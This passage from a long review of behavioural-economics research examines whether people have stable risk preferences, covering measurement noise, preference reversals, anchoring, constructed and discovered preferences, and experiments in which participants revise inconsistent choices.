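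Random error is unlikely to explain the disagreement. When Chapman and colleagues repeated these measures, the two sets of answers had correlations of 0.64 to 0.76, so people answered each kind of question fairly consistently. The correlation was 0.75 for the buying price, among the highest, and 0.70 for the selling price. Both prices are for the same sort of ticket, so the difference between them can't come from comparing different areas of life, such as savings and skiing.

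The two groups of questions differ mainly in what they hold fixed. Those in the first group describe a lottery and ask for an amount of money, while most in the second start from an amount of money. Chapman and colleagues think people may treat the fixed item as their starting point, but say current theories don't fit the whole pattern. Oddly, people who were more averse to risk when losses were at stake would pay more for a ticket (0.30).

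Attitudes to unknown and randomly drawn mixes formed a third group, largely unrelated to the other two. Three components accounted for 66% of the variation in the nine measures.

Measures of social preference also fell into three groups: generosity, willingness to punish, and dislike of inequality. People who sent back a large share when a partner had trusted them a lot also tended to do so when the partner had trusted them little, with a corrected correlation of 0.86. But giving in a dictator game correlated only 0.25 with dislike of having more than others, which is the reason people give in Fehr and Schmidt's inequality model.

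### Noise does not close the gap with self-ratings

The answer depends heavily on which measures one compares, as the panel averages from Bagaïni and colleagues show. The table applies Spearman's formula to these averages, using a correlation of 0.10 between behavioural and propensity measures.

| Pair of measures | Observed correlation | Reliabilities | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two behavioural | 0.20 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.80 |
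| Two propensity | 0.41 | 0.61 and 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Two frequency | 0.21 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Behavioural and propensity | 0.10 | 0.25 and 0.61 | 0.26 |

On these figures, noise could explain most of the disagreement between lottery tasks, but not the disagreement between lottery tasks and self-ratings. Even if both measures were free of error, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that if you compared two people, the one who was more daring on one measure would also be more daring on the other only about 58% of the time.

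The figure of 0.80 is fragile because it comes from dividing by a small number, 0.25. If the true reliability of the tasks were 0.20, the corrected correlation would be 1. At 0.40 it would be 0.50, and at 0.15 it would be 1.33, which is impossible. Dividing by 0.25 also multiplies sampling error by four. In a sample of 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.38, and the correction widens that range to about 0 to 1.5. Gillen and colleagues interpret an ORIV correlation above 1 as strong evidence that the true value is 1. That is reasonable when the measures are fairly reliable and the sample is large, but with very noisy tasks such a value could easily arise by chance.

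The Basel-Berlin study gives much lower figures. If we treat Frey and colleagues' average six-month retest correlations as reliabilities, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation between behavioural measures from 0.08 to only about 0.17, and the correlation between behavioural and propensity measures from 0.06 to about 0.11. These are rough calculations from averages, but the gap between behaviour and self-report clearly remains. The behavioural measures may correlate weakly with one another because the tasks are varied.

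Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement, which is also evidence against noise as the main cause of disagreement. If noise were the main cause, pairs of reliable measures should agree much better than pairs of noisy ones. But frequency measures are about as reliable as self-ratings and agree with each other only half as well. For example, someone can drink heavily every year and never gamble. Noise could still matter despite the 1% figure. If most measures of one kind are about equally noisy, noise lowers all of their correlations by a similar amount and explains little of the variation among them. And because the behavioural measures are the noisiest, some of the effect of noise may appear as a difference between kinds of measure.

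Crosetto and colleagues' two-week experiment is better evidence that noise alone doesn't explain why the measures disagree, because averaging repeated answers barely improved the agreement between them.

### How random choices can look like a preference

In many risk tasks, error pushes scores mostly in one direction, rather than up as often as down, as assumed so far. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke et al., 2022) gives the example of a task with ten choices between a safer and a riskier option, in which the riskier one pays more on average in seven. A risk-neutral person would choose the safer option three times, but someone picking at random would choose it about five times and so appear to dislike risk.

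The same reasoning applies to the tasks in earlier sections. The table compares a risk-neutral person with someone who answers completely at random.

| Task | Risk-neutral answer | Average random answer | Random answers look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Laury list, 10 rows | Safer option 4 times | Safer option 5 times | Cautious |
| Eckel-Grossman menu | Lottery 5 or 6 | Between lotteries 3 and 4 | Cautious |
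| Investment game | Invest everything | Invest half | Cautious |
| Falk and colleagues' list, 21 rows | Lottery 10 or 11 times | Lottery 10 or 11 times | Risk neutral |
| Bomb task | 50 boxes | 50 boxes | Risk neutral |

On Holzmeister and Stefan's version of the Holt-Laury list, five safe choices imply an r between 0.15 and 0.41. A student who answered at random without reading the questions could make five safe choices and so get an ordinary score for risk aversion. Few people answer every question at random, but occasional random answers will move a person's score part of the way towards this range.

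Repeating a task doesn't reveal errors that a person makes consistently. A careless person will tend to look cautious on the Holt-Laury list in both January and June, so her carelessness raises the retest correlation, and ORIV estimates include it as part of her preference. She will tend to look cautious on the menu too, which raises the correlation between the two tasks. Complicated questions can also push many people's errors in the same direction.

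Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues used this idea to explain conflicting reports about intelligence and risk. Some studies had found that people who did better on reasoning tests were less risk averse, and others had found that they were more risk averse. The team's meta-analysis of 30 studies with 62 estimates found no credible relationship overall. The apparent relationships depended on whether random choices in a given task looked cautious or daring. People with lower test scores probably made more errors, and these errors looked like different preferences in different tasks.

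This explanation may not cover every measure of risk preference. Among the Swedish twins, men who had scored higher on the army's reasoning tests at about 18 were more willing to take risks some four decades later, both in their self-ratings and in their answers about lotteries. People don't have to evaluate a gamble to rate themselves, so random choices between lotteries can't explain the self-rating result.

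## Does the way of asking create the preference?

How people are asked often determines which option they appear to prefer, at least for gambles and other things they rarely have to price. Many people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one, and careless mistakes can't explain the pattern. Some researchers conclude that people form their preferences while answering. Others think people already have a preference but make errors when they turn it into a number.

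### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students 12 pairs of imaginary bets. The two bets in each pair were worth about the same on average. The results below are from six of the pairs, and the other six gave nearly identical results.

| | Win | Lose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
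| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

The students first picked the bet they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

Suppose a woman picks the safer of two bets, then sets her lowest selling price at $3.80 for that bet and $7 for the riskier one. Each price should equal her certainty equivalent for that bet, so the bet she prefers should have the higher price. No value of r fits both her choice and her prices, and no other utility function does either.

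The students chose the safer bet about half the time but priced the riskier one higher in 88% of cases. Of the students, 73% priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, was rare, and 83% never made it. Students said they felt just as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about the others, so they weren't just indifferent between the bets.

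On average, students asked $3.56 more than the riskier bets were worth, but only 7 cents less than the safer bets were worth. In a second experiment, participants named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for. Their prices for the riskier bets fell to about the average payoff, and reversals became less common.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then coached 14 students individually and let them play for real money, but 11 still reversed at least once. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of an interview about two roulette bets, one student chose a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. But he priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550.

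Someone who traded on those answers would lose money without playing either bet. The experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and then buy the safer bet back for 400. He would again hold neither bet, but he would have 150 fewer points.

Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the effect among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, so it isn't confined to students. For one pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the riskier one.

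### Economists try to remove the effect

Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit these results as evidence about economics. They listed thirteen possible flaws and designed experiments to address them. They offered special incentives, controlled for winnings and task order, let participants say they were indifferent, and checked whether people asked high prices because they were used to bargaining as sellers. They also had economists run the study, because participants might have behaved oddly in the original experiments knowing that the experimenters were psychologists.

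The reversals persisted. Grether and Plott concluded that the problem was more basic than intransitivity, and that people might not be maximising anything even in very simple choices.

Other economists raised the stakes, and one put the cash on the desk in front of the participant. According to Slovic, these changes made preference reversals somewhat less frequent, but many remained. Experimenters eventually eliminated them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

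### Why ordinary slips are not enough

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether careless answers could produce their results. Suppose that people truly prefer the safer bet in a proportion p of cases and would say so in both tasks if they made no mistakes. They slip with probability e when choosing and f when pricing. The chance that someone chooses the safer bet and prices the riskier one higher is then

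p(1 − e)f + (1 − p)e(1 − f),

and the chance of the opposite reversal is

(1 − p)(1 − e)f + pe(1 − f).

Suppose each person has one true preference between two bets, and their choices and prices disagree only because of careless mistakes. Let p be the share of true preferences that favor the bet with the better chance of winning. If p is 0.5, the two kinds of disagreement should be equally common, however careless people are. In the first experiment in "Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions" (1971), people chose the likelier bet but put a higher price on the other in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. No other value of p fits the full set of results either, because p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, and it can never exceed 0.25.

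This rules out slips that are equally likely in both directions, but not errors that mostly push one way. Someone who named any price at random between zero and the top prize would price the $16 bet above the $4 bet seven times in eight, because the range of possible prices is much wider. The students priced the safer bets close to their average payoff, so they clearly weren't pricing those at random, but they could have been much less accurate about the long shots. Collins and James (2015) argue that the form of the answer and randomness in choice together explain the reversals.

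On that view, people may still have a stable preference. But averaging many selling prices would not recover it, because these errors are biased in one direction, like those from careless answers on a Holt-Laury list.

### Intransitive preferences, inconsistent methods or a bad payment rule

Economists and psychologists have proposed three main explanations for the reversals, and these explanations depart to different degrees from the ordinary idea of a preference.

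Perhaps preferences are intransitive. The woman in the example likes the safer bet more than the riskier one, the riskier one as much as $7, $7 more than $3.80, and $3.80 as much as the safer bet, so her preferences form a cycle. In 1983, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a theory that allows such cycles by assuming that people weigh the regret they would feel if the other option turned out better. A person's preferences between pairs of options could then be stable even if they didn't rank all the options in a single order.

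Perhaps procedure invariance fails, and the riskier bet isn't worth $7 to her when she has to choose. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished this from intransitivity by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sum between the prices they had put on the two bets, which for her could be $5.

| Riskier bet or $5? | Safer bet or $5? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier bet | $5 | Her choices are intransitive |
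| $5 | $5 | She overpriced the riskier bet |
| Riskier bet | Safer bet | She underpriced the safer bet |
| $5 | Safer bet | She did both |

Between 40% and 50% of responses were preference reversals. Only 10% of these reversals were intransitive, and nearly two thirds came from overpricing the riskier bet. "Overpricing" here means only that a person's price was too high to match her choices, which may not reflect her true preferences either.

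The third explanation is that the payment rule causes the reversals. When participants play for real money, a random offer usually decides whether they sell their ticket. Naming the ticket's true value is the best strategy for anyone who follows expected utility theory, but other people may treat the random offer and the bet as one large lottery and do better by naming another price. Charles Holt in 1986, and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra in 1987, used this kind of argument to show that reversals can occur without intransitive preferences.

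This explanation is the most comforting for economists, since the person's ranking would be intact and only the instrument would be faulty. But it can't fully explain the reversals, because they were most lopsided in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, where nobody drew an offer or paid for a ticket.

### Why prizes matter more in prices

If the method is responsible, something about setting a price must draw people towards the bigger prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, but not far enough. A 99% chance of $4 needs hardly any adjustment, but for a 33% chance of $16, stopping too early leaves a price far above $4. People choosing between the bets have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly.

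Later work made the more general claim that people give more weight to information in the same units as their answer. A price is in dollars, so a bet's dollar payoffs count for more when people price it. When Slovic and two colleagues replaced money prizes with things like a week's pass to the cinema, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. In another experiment, a computer recorded which figures people looked at, and those who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

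If that is right, reversals should occur even without risk. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74% took the earlier payment, but when people named the smallest immediate sum they would accept for each, 75% put a higher value on the later one. For a person with linear utility and a constant discount rate, the two payments are equally good at a rate of about 13.6% a year. Many of the same people therefore had a rate above 13.6% when they chose and below it when they named a price.

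A related effect appears when people trade lives against money. Some participants chose between two road safety programmes, one with 500 deaths a year at a cost of $55 million and the other with 570 deaths at $12 million, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives. Others saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. People can easily justify a choice based on the most important feature, but to fill in a number they have to work out how much money to trade for each life saved.

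### Preferences built while answering

Slovic interprets these results as evidence that people construct their preferences when asked. He illustrates this theory of constructed preference with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls the pitches as he sees them, which corresponds to the idea that people have values and report them with some bias. The second calls them as they are, which corresponds to the idea that people know their values as they know the multiplication table. The third says they aren't anything until he calls them, and Slovic thinks the evidence fits this umpire best.

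The theory covers only options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Someone who prefers tea to coffee presumably doesn't construct that preference anew each time. When judging the more difficult options, people may start from a number and adjust it, go by the most important feature, ignore whatever the options have in common, or look for a reason they could defend. The wording of the question and the form of the answer influence which of these strategies they use.

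In the strongest version of the theory, people have no stable underlying preferences. David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggests that there may be nothing for people to maximise, because they have many goals that can't all be measured on one scale. Their preferences would then be incomplete, as the first section uses the term, and the researcher's question would create the missing ones.

People who make up a preference on the spot can still answer consistently, because they can construct the answer the same way each time. The student at the roulette wheel gave the same order every time he chose and the opposite order every time he named prices. Chapman and colleagues' American participants repeated their buying and selling prices fairly consistently, although the two kinds of price were almost unrelated. A high test-retest correlation therefore doesn't show that a person retrieved the answer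 from memory.

The theory matters for policy because governments sometimes value clean air or wetlands by asking people what they would pay. In one experiment, participants tended to choose an improvement in air quality over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% made this reversal. A government would therefore rank the two differently depending on whether it asked people for choices or prices. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommended that researchers help people build a value deliberately, one aspect at a time, instead of assuming that a survey uncovers a value they already hold.

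### Prices from a Social Security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, went further by trying to set people's valuations with an arbitrary number. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that either answer could lead to a real purchase.

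| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

An anchor, a number with no connection to the products, roughly tripled what people would pay. Yet more than 95% of students still valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. People don't know what a thing is worth to them, but once they have settled on one price, they set other prices relative to it. A student who has agreed to pay $25 for the average wine will pay more than $25 for the rare one.

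To rule out the possibility that the students were just unsure what the products were like, Ariely and colleagues had people listen to an unpleasant noise and then say how much money they would need to hear it again. In one experiment, they first asked some people whether 10 cents would be enough and others whether 50 cents would. The first group went on to ask for 40 cents on average, and the second for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between them hadn't closed after nine rounds.

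Trading didn't remove the effect of the anchor either. In an auction for the same job, bids within each group of six to eight people converged, but the level depended on the group's anchor. People given a 10-cent anchor earned an average of 8 cents per noise, while those given a one-dollar anchor earned 59 cents.

The first anchor also mattered more than later ones. Some people considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents for three different noises, while others considered the same amounts in reverse. For the last noise, the first group asked for 45 cents and the second for 63, even though the first group had just considered 90 cents and the second 10.

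Stable answers on a retest are weak evidence that people had a preference before they were first asked, because they may remember their first answer and repeat it. Buying less of a product when its price rises is weak evidence too. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would do the same.

One of the experiments also suggests that people do have some underlying preference. After pricing noises of up to ten minutes, 90 students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. Students with high Social Security numbers had demanded far more money (an average of $5.76, against $3.55), but they did not rank the noise as more annoying. So their dislike of the noise may have been stable, and the anchor may have changed how many dollars they demanded for a given amount of annoyance.

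### Smaller effects in later studies

Later experiments have mostly found weaker anchoring. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries, according to results Jason Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. The lottery result matters most for risk preference, but it conflicts with a 1989 experiment, described by Ariely and colleagues, in which anchors changed certainty equivalents.

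*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) presented a new test and a model of why first findings deserve caution. Suppose one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, and experiments detect 80% of true effects but also report an effect for 5% of false hypotheses. Testing 1,000 hypotheses will then produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so more than a third of the discoveries will be wrong.

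Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new data were entirely consistent with the original and that the team had misread them as a failure to replicate. An estimate can be too imprecise to rule out either zero or the original effect, in which case it provides little evidence for or against the original finding.

A pooled estimate is more useful than either side's reading of one experiment. *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found that anchors had a moderate effect on what people would pay or accept, smaller than in the early studies. Arbitrary numbers seem to affect prices, but the tripling among the business students is a poor guide to the size of the effect. A moderate effect is compatible with people already having some values before they are asked.

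### Values as ranks in a sample

In another group of theories, each answer is the output of a rough calculation. One of these is decision by sampling, which Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006. In this theory, people judge an amount of money without any utility function in their heads, by comparing it with a few other amounts, from memory or from the questions in front of them, and counting how many are smaller.

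Suppose the amounts that come to mind are 2, 5, 8, 15 and 40 euros. A prize of 20 euros is larger than four of the five, so its value is 0.8, and a prize of 50 euros is larger than all of them, so its value is 1. An even chance of 50 euros or nothing is then worth 0.5, so the person prefers a sure 20 euros, although the gamble pays 25 euros on average. If the amounts that come to mind are instead 5, 25, 35, 40 and 45 euros, the sure 20 euros is larger than only one of them and is worth 0.2, so the same person takes the gamble.

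On this theory, people are usually risk averse because small sums are more common in daily life than large ones. The theory also predicts that researchers can change a person's apparent utility function by changing the other amounts in the questionnaire. Stewart and two colleagues reported this effect in 2015. A team of economists and psychologists reproduced it in 2019 but interpreted it differently, so it is not settled whether the way people valued money had actually changed.

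According to decision by sampling, people have no stable preference for risk, but they do keep the same method of comparison and a store of memories to compare against. If a person's everyday dealings with money stay much the same, her answers may look stable from year to year, but a questionnaire with unusual numbers can change them.

### Unsure of one's own valuation

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber's theory of cognitive uncertainty, published in 2023, does keep a true valuation. People have one but can't work it out exactly, and the less sure they are, the more they drift towards some default answer:

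stated value = λ × true value + (1 − λ) × default.

Here λ is 1 for someone who is completely sure and falls towards 0 as doubt grows. A risk-neutral woman with a λ of 0.8 might treat any odds as even when in doubt. Her default for a $100 prize would then be $50.

| Lottery | True value | Stated value | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $100 | $10 | $18 | −0.34 |
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 | $50 | 0 |
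| 90% chance of $100 | $90 | $82 | 0.47 |

A researcher would call her risk seeking on the first lottery and clearly risk averse on the last, even though she is neither. A researcher using prospect theory would say the same answers show that she overweights small chances and underweights large ones.

To measure this doubt, Enke and Graeber asked people how certain they were that the price they had just given was close to their true value. People who were less certain gave prices that varied less with the odds. More complicated lotteries also made people less certain and their prices less sensitive to the odds, which suggests that doubt is a cause of the pattern.

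This account is one of the more hopeful ones for measuring preferences, because a researcher who knows how unsure people are can try to correct for it. But the correction only makes sense when people are unsure because the calculation is hard. If they are unsure because they don't know what they want, there is no true value to recover.

### The same pattern without risk

If calculation errors cause the standard patterns of risk taking, those patterns should also appear when there is no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by pairing lotteries with what he calls mirrors. A lottery might pay $25 with a 10% chance. Its mirror pays 10% of $25 for certain, which is $2.50. Someone who loves long shots could reasonably value the lottery at $4, but a taste for risk can't make the mirror worth more than $2.50.

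According to the research blog Data Colada, prospect theory predicts that people will pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of $100 and more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. Oprea's participants made similar errors with the mirrors, often to the same degree. They behaved as if they were overweighting small chances and fearing losses, even though the mirrors involved no chance and nobody could lose. Those who did this most with the mirrors also tended to do it most with the lotteries.

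In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and attributed the similar valuations of lotteries and mirrors to a confusing design. They found that the similarity came from the 75% of participants who had got at least one comprehension question wrong. These participants also valued a clearly worse option above a better one 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. The other 25% largely valued the mirrors correctly.

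In his 2025 *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea wrote that some of these criticisms refute claims he never made. He says he argued only that complexity influences how people value lotteries. He also denied having rejected prospect theory, which he regards as a description of what people do, while he sees his experiment as evidence about why they do it.

Part of the dispute is about his critics' use of medians, which Oprea said could shift with a small change in the data and represent people's overall tendencies poorly. Simonsohn (2025) defended the use of medians in *"Complexity" 2*. Suppose five people value a $2.50 mirror at $2.50, $2.50, $2.50, $6 and $12. The median is $2.50, so the typical person made no mistake, but the mean is $5.10, so the group as a whole overvalued the mirror. Both figures are accurate, but we can't tell from either why two people were so far off.

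The argument depends on why those two people priced the mirror like a lottery. If they misread the instructions and thought it was a lottery, a stable taste for risk could explain both prices. If they understood the mirror but couldn't be bothered to work out 10% of $25, the same shortcut probably affected their lottery prices too. The careful quarter can't settle this for everyone else, because people who find the sums easy are the least likely to show an effect of complexity.

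In either case, Oprea's result is compatible with a stable risk preference. People who misprice a guaranteed payment may also dislike uncertainty. To test for this, researchers could make sure that everyone understands the difference between the risky and guaranteed versions, have each person value both, and treat only the gap between the two prices as an attitude to risk.

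## Do people settle on one answer when they reconsider?

People often correct contradictions in their answers about risk when these are pointed out, but few remove all of them. Even after correction, a person's answers in one session only partly match those in the next. The strongest reply to the evidence that preferences are constructed requires more consistency than this. It holds that first answers are unreliable because people haven't had a chance to think, and that practice, feedback and reflection would uncover a preference they already had.

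### Discovering a preference through practice

In 1996, Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, under which people learn what they prefer but their underlying preferences don't change. In his account, people choose impulsively and short-sightedly when they first face an unfamiliar task. With incentives, practice and feedback, their choices become more systematic, and in a market they eventually take account of how other people will choose.

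If reconsidering helps people find out what they want, arbitrary differences in their first answers should disappear. Evidence from repeated markets is mixed. Markets with feedback and harsh penalties eliminated preference reversals, but in Ariely and colleagues' auctions, each group's bids converged on a level that depended on its anchor. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions tended to move towards the previous round's market price. Bids can therefore converge even if the market hasn't helped people find out what they want.

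Experiments that repeat individual choices avoid this influence. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews several. Later choices generally fit expected utility theory better, though in some cases only if participants saw how their gambles turned out. Substantial departures usually remained. Breig and Feldman had people make 25 risky choices twice and then revise some of them. On an index where 1 means perfect consistency with the theory, the average rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the way to 1. Participants might have come closer if they could have revised every choice.

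### When exploring is costly

People can discover some preferences only by trying things. Delaney and colleagues found in 2020 that people may not fully discover their preferences when trying things is costly, according to *Experimental methods* (Caferra, Morone and Pierno, 2025).

Suppose a woman's usual lunch is worth 5 euros to her. Another dish at the same price is equally likely to be worth 1 euro or 7 euros to her, and she has to eat it to find out which. She loses 1 euro on average by trying it, because its expected worth is 4 euros. If she likes it, she gains 2 euros on every later day, so with n days left after the trial, her expected gain is 0.5 × 2 × n, or n euros. Trying it is worthwhile if she has more than one day left. But if the canteen that serves it charges a one-off fee of 10 euros, she needs more than 11 days. With ten days left, she will sensibly stick to her usual lunch.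 Half the people in her position would have preferred the other dish but will never learn this, and their choices would look perfectly stable on a retest.

Caferra and colleagues gave 97 economics students in Bari a menu of lotteries and a price list, each in two versions, before and after 24 practice rounds per task. In each round, students rolled a twenty-sided die and wrote down what they would have won. Practice produced no systematic shift in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, a menu of five lotteries, it produced a barely detectable shift towards riskier choices.

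Some students may still have discovered that they were bolder than they thought, and others that they were more cautious. Closer agreement between a student's menu and list answers after practice would be better evidence of discovery. Confusion may also explain some of the changes, since students who made recording errors while practising with the price lists were more likely to become more risk averse.

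### Changing the choice or dropping the rule

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) told people when their choices contradicted rules they had chosen to follow, which practice alone doesn't do. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first considered six rules from the theory of choice. For each rule, they decided whether to have it determine their lottery or to choose one themselves, and this decision could affect their pay. They then chose between lotteries that had led people to break these rules in earlier experiments.

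One rule is that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. Suppose a participant accepts this rule and is then offered three lotteries, a 20% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $6, and a 20% chance of $7. She picks the $10 lottery. When the $7 lottery is removed, she picks the $6 lottery instead. At the end of the experiment, she sees the rule next to her two choices. She can change either choice, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

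Participants accepted the rules about 85% of the time, but accepting a rule didn't make them any less likely to break it. In 468 cases, their lottery choices broke a rule they had accepted. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the contradiction in place in 37%. In the remaining 3%, they made other combinations of changes.

| Rule | Contradictions | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left as it was |
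|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore the removal of an unchosen option | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a change in a part that both lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep your choice when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
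| Take the lottery with better chances of a high prize, whatever counts as high | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck regard the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. The contradictions that participants left in place are harder to interpret. Some participants may have been tired, since in a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost $1, participants left 33% of contradictions unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 65% at the last. Others may not have understood the problem. The last rule in the table was the most popular, with 90% accepting it, yet participants corrected its violations least often.

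### Conflicting retirement plans

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments that determined how much they could spend each year from age 65. The students saw the same investments in several forms. The researchers then showed them pairs of their own conflicting answers without stating a general rule.

For example, one plan begins with a coin flip. Heads gives $150,000 a year, and tails leads to a second flip for $108,000 or $52,000. The same plan can appear as a single lottery with a 50% chance of $150,000 and a 25% chance of each of the other amounts. If a student preferred this plan to a riskier one in the first form but not in the second, Benjamin and colleagues showed her both answers and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. She could change one, both or neither. If her choices formed a cycle, she could rank the options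 or refuse to.

Each session included two rounds of each kind of question, and 237 students returned for another session two to four weeks later. The table shows their results.

| | First answers, first session | Final answers, second session |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between forms, as a share of those possible | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Cycles, as a share of those possible | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| Median number of conflicts between forms, out of 19 | 6 | 1 |
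| Students with no conflicts between forms | 4.0% | 33.8% |

About two thirds of the students still had at least one conflict at the end. The number was still falling in the last rounds, so more rounds might have reduced it further.

One kind of conflict did not become less common. Some students' choice between a sure $72,000 and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000 depended on whether they had earlier turned down a safe $100,000. This happened in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. These students may have cared about what they had given up, but no simple theory of regret or loss explains the results, because turning down the $100,000 made about as many of them more cautious as bolder.

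Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a model in which each student has a CRRA coefficient and makes random errors. The error variance fell by about 70% after reflection, with no detectable change in average risk aversion. This is consistent with reflection removing noise from a fixed preference, but the model can't test whether such a preference exists, because it assumes one and counts every departure from it as error.

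The students' own explanations are more ambiguous. When they changed an answer, 45.7% said they had made a mistake the first time, while 38.4% said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues think the second group had come to understand their preferences better, but Slovic could equally say they had constructed new ones.

### The objection to an inner rational agent

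Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with better reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach models people as rational agents trapped inside a psychological shell. In their view, economists use psychology to explain the shell's errors but assume the agent is rational, without explaining how it forms its preferences.

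They don't deny that people make mistakes. Someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake, because we can rank the tariffs by price. But in one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being given a mug is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

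The same problem arises in a famous case of someone correcting himself. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage discussed two choices based on an example by the economist Maurice Allais.

- The first is between $500,000 for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- The second is between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

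Many people take the sure $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from both options. Savage initially made these choices too, then reversed the second and said he had corrected an error. Reversing the first instead would have made him just as consistent.

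Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by arguing that it requires only structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. It doesn't require procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. On this account, purification doesn't need the hidden inner reasoner that critics accuse it of inventing. But several sets of preferences may fit together equally well, as in Savage's case, so we can't tell from coherence alone which set belongs to the person.

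### Do people revise to please the experimenter?

The revision experiments partly address the objection from Infante and colleagues, because the participants themselves decided whether they had made a mistake and which answer to keep. The experiments don't address it if participants were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether participants would follow any rule they were shown by including the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Participants accepted these opposite rules about 10% of the time. When they broke one they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it in 20% of cases, compared with 47% for the sensible rules. Willingness to follow any rule therefore seems to explain only part of the result. Benjamin and colleagues object that a sensible rule can still look like the right answer,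 and that an absurd one gives people no reason to reject it.

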